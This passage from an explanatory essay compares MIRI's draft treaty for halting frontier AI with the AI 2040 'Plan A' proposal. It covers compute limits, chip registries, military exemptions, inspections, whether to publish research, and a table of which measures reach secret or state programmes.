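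The treaty also has to deal with countries that never join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. They would start with export controls and sanctions against a country that continued. If these failed, members could disrupt its AI development by other means, and the later post explicitly includes destroying its data centres. One reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel. The reply compared the problem to keeping other weapons of mass destruction from criminals and pointed out that few people know how to build frontier AI. That is a reason to expect cartels to fail for now, but it may not hold after decades of cheaper training.

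Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would forgo useful AI, investors would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This comparison is fair only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who doubts that will think the proposal gives governments definite new powers to guard against a speculative danger.

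### When the limits reach ordinary computers

Scher and colleagues at MIRI note that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, so governments would have to lower the size of the clusters they monitor at the same rate. A limit that started at 16 H100s would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years, and to a chip a tenth as fast after about four and a half. Monitoring would then have to cover people's gaming computers. The team doubts that anyone could do this and considers trying morally undesirable in any case, which is one of its main reasons for restricting research into better methods.

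Astral Codex Ten gives less weight to the risk of secret training on consumer devices. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. If production of consumer chips approached twice its present level, governments could tax the chips or require designs unsuitable for AI training, and people still wouldn't need a licence for a laptop.

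This answers the charge that Plan A would begin as a surveillance state, but it is less convincing about the later years. After three years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, the same training would take only 0.2% to 0.4% of the world's devices. Plan A would also slow progress in methods to try to prevent this, so the freedom of ordinary computer users would depend on restricting researchers. A rule that covered only chips would just delay the choice between searching homes and tolerating dangerous training runs.

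### A treaty that lets development continue

Plan A would let the leading companies keep developing AI under a shared limit on capability. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would raise that limit at the same rate once inspectors were in the data centres, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the systems and a share of the wealth.

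*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, separates data centres into two kinds. One kind would only run approved models for customers. The other would allow experiments and training, and auditors would watch it far more closely because an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could start there. This separation addresses a secret breach in a known building, which a register of chips would not reveal.

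Under the plan, companies could no longer publish the weights of new models from 2030. Astral Codex Ten calls this a real loss of freedom, but suggests that open-weight models might be too expensive to give away by then. To keep power dispersed, the plan would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough compute could build similar ones. It predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. The blog's concern is that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the duty to publish research.

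An agreement may be hard to reach. Zvi reports that two commentators think Washington would insist on a deal that preserved American superiority and China would refuse one. He expects a deal to be difficult but notes that many treaties looked impossible until governments signed them. In a comment on his post, a member of the scenario's team estimates a chance of about 10% that, even with the deal in force, a hidden project would build AI as good as top experts by 2040 without being found.

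### Governments that exempt themselves

Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from the rules. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons to meet severe political resistance. Large data centres may be easier to include, since inspectors could verify how much training happens there without examining a weapon. But a treaty that exempted military data centres would not cover the programmes that the other side feared most.

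Even a treaty without exemptions can let its most powerful members avoid inspection. MIRI's draft treaty creates a council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Its proactive decisions require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory unless another clause prevents it. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's independent intelligence work.

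Plan A relies more on routine access to data centres, but officials would still have to interpret what they found. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that somebody must decide whether a gap in the records is an accounting error or a secret programme, and that this person will usually work for one of the two governments.

### Whether to publish the research

Published AI research lets outsiders notice dangerous work, but a hidden laboratory can read it too. Plan A would publish everything except the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details. Anyone could read the code and pay for time to run experiments on the latest models.

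The best argument in *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is that somebody has to judge whether each new system is safe, and most of the people with enough information to do so now work for the companies that want to release it. The paper treats bad regulation as a greater danger than hidden projects. Publication would let academics, competitors and foreign experts find mistakes that a few officials might miss. It would also make cheating riskier, because a company could not predict which analyses strangers would run on its records. Publication would weaken the motive to race as well. A company might otherwise develop models that reason in a form people cannot read, for fear that a competitor will do so first, but with open research it could see that nobody else was trying.

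Writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR supports this from experience. When METR assessed risks at several leading companies, it had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. The evaluator quotes a friend who compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" The evaluator concedes that total openness would destroy extremely valuable company secrets and much of the American lead. Independent audits are more likely than total openness.

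Critics reply that AI advanced so quickly because of openness. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader cites the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on that published idea. He is the reader who expects researchers to find a method that needs only modest hardware, and he does not want it published. He would restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearances and have Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories.

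*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes making it illegal to publish some AI research without an export licence. Most scientists obey the law, and those who didn't would have to work without funding or respectable colleagues. The MIRI post gives a guess that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, progress in methods would fall to about a third of its present rate. It also cites early research which found that about two thirds of recent innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100 chips provide. A hidden group with few chips could therefore test many ideas, though it would still struggle to apply them at full scale.

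That finding supports the critics' fear, but secrecy may be much harder to achieve than they suppose. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* makes a rough guess that about 67% of new algorithms would reach outsiders if companies published their research, and 47% if they worked behind a security barrier and released only edited reports, because researchers would still go home and remember what they had learned. Ordinary secrecy would thus remove most public scrutiny and still let nearly half of the algorithms out. Cutting the figure to 14% would require keeping researchers on site and forbidding them to communicate with anyone outside.

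Keeping the weights secret while publishing everything else would also require care. The plan limits outgoing data from research sites to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, someone could copy out a model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, in 23 days. Astral Codex Ten's claim that stealing the weights over the network would take decades holds only for far larger models. As a further protection, the plan also copies all outgoing data to a public record.

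Much of the dispute comes from what each side would allow the visible laboratories to do. Under Plan A they would keep building new systems, so many people would need to be able to check them. Under MIRI's treaty there would be no new frontier systems to check, and publishing an improvement would mainly help someone who was cheating. The case for openness also depends on governments controlling the chips, so that a hidden project that learns a new method still lacks the chips to use it fully. The voluntary agreements of 2026 don't give governments that control. Until they have it, the critics have the better case on new training methods, though not on test results or safety arguments.

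Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because a government can publish a method later if keeping it secret turns out to be a mistake, but it cannot withdraw one it has already published. According to a commenter who interviewed him, a co-author of the plan has also conceded that regulation would have to be the main way to slow new methods, because openness alone would not remove the motive to find them.

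### Which settings each measure reaches

| Measure | Secret breach by a firm | Firm outside the agreement | Secret state programme | Small or scattered groups | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws based on compute or revenue | Partly, if the firm had to report the work | Yes, if it serves the market concerned | No | Rarely | In force in the EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
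| Chip registry and location checks | Yes, for undeclared sites | Partly, by limiting its supply | Only for chips registered before diversion | Little | Proposed |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Little | Yes, if it rents | Little | Yes, if they rent | Required for some American chip sales |
| Protection and rewards for insiders | Yes | Where the law protects its staff | Very little | Little | Protection in California; rewards for AI cases only suggested |
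| MIRI's treaty | Yes | Yes, through its government or by force | Partly | Partly | Draft |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes, through its government | Partly | Partly | Recommendation |

No measure fully deals with a government that sets chips aside before anyone registers them and entrusts them to loyal staff. Domestic law does not help, because the same government enforces it, and a register would list only the chips that government chose to declare. A treaty would stop the secret stock from growing and give other countries a right to ask questions, but they would still depend on spies, defectors and luck to find the chips.
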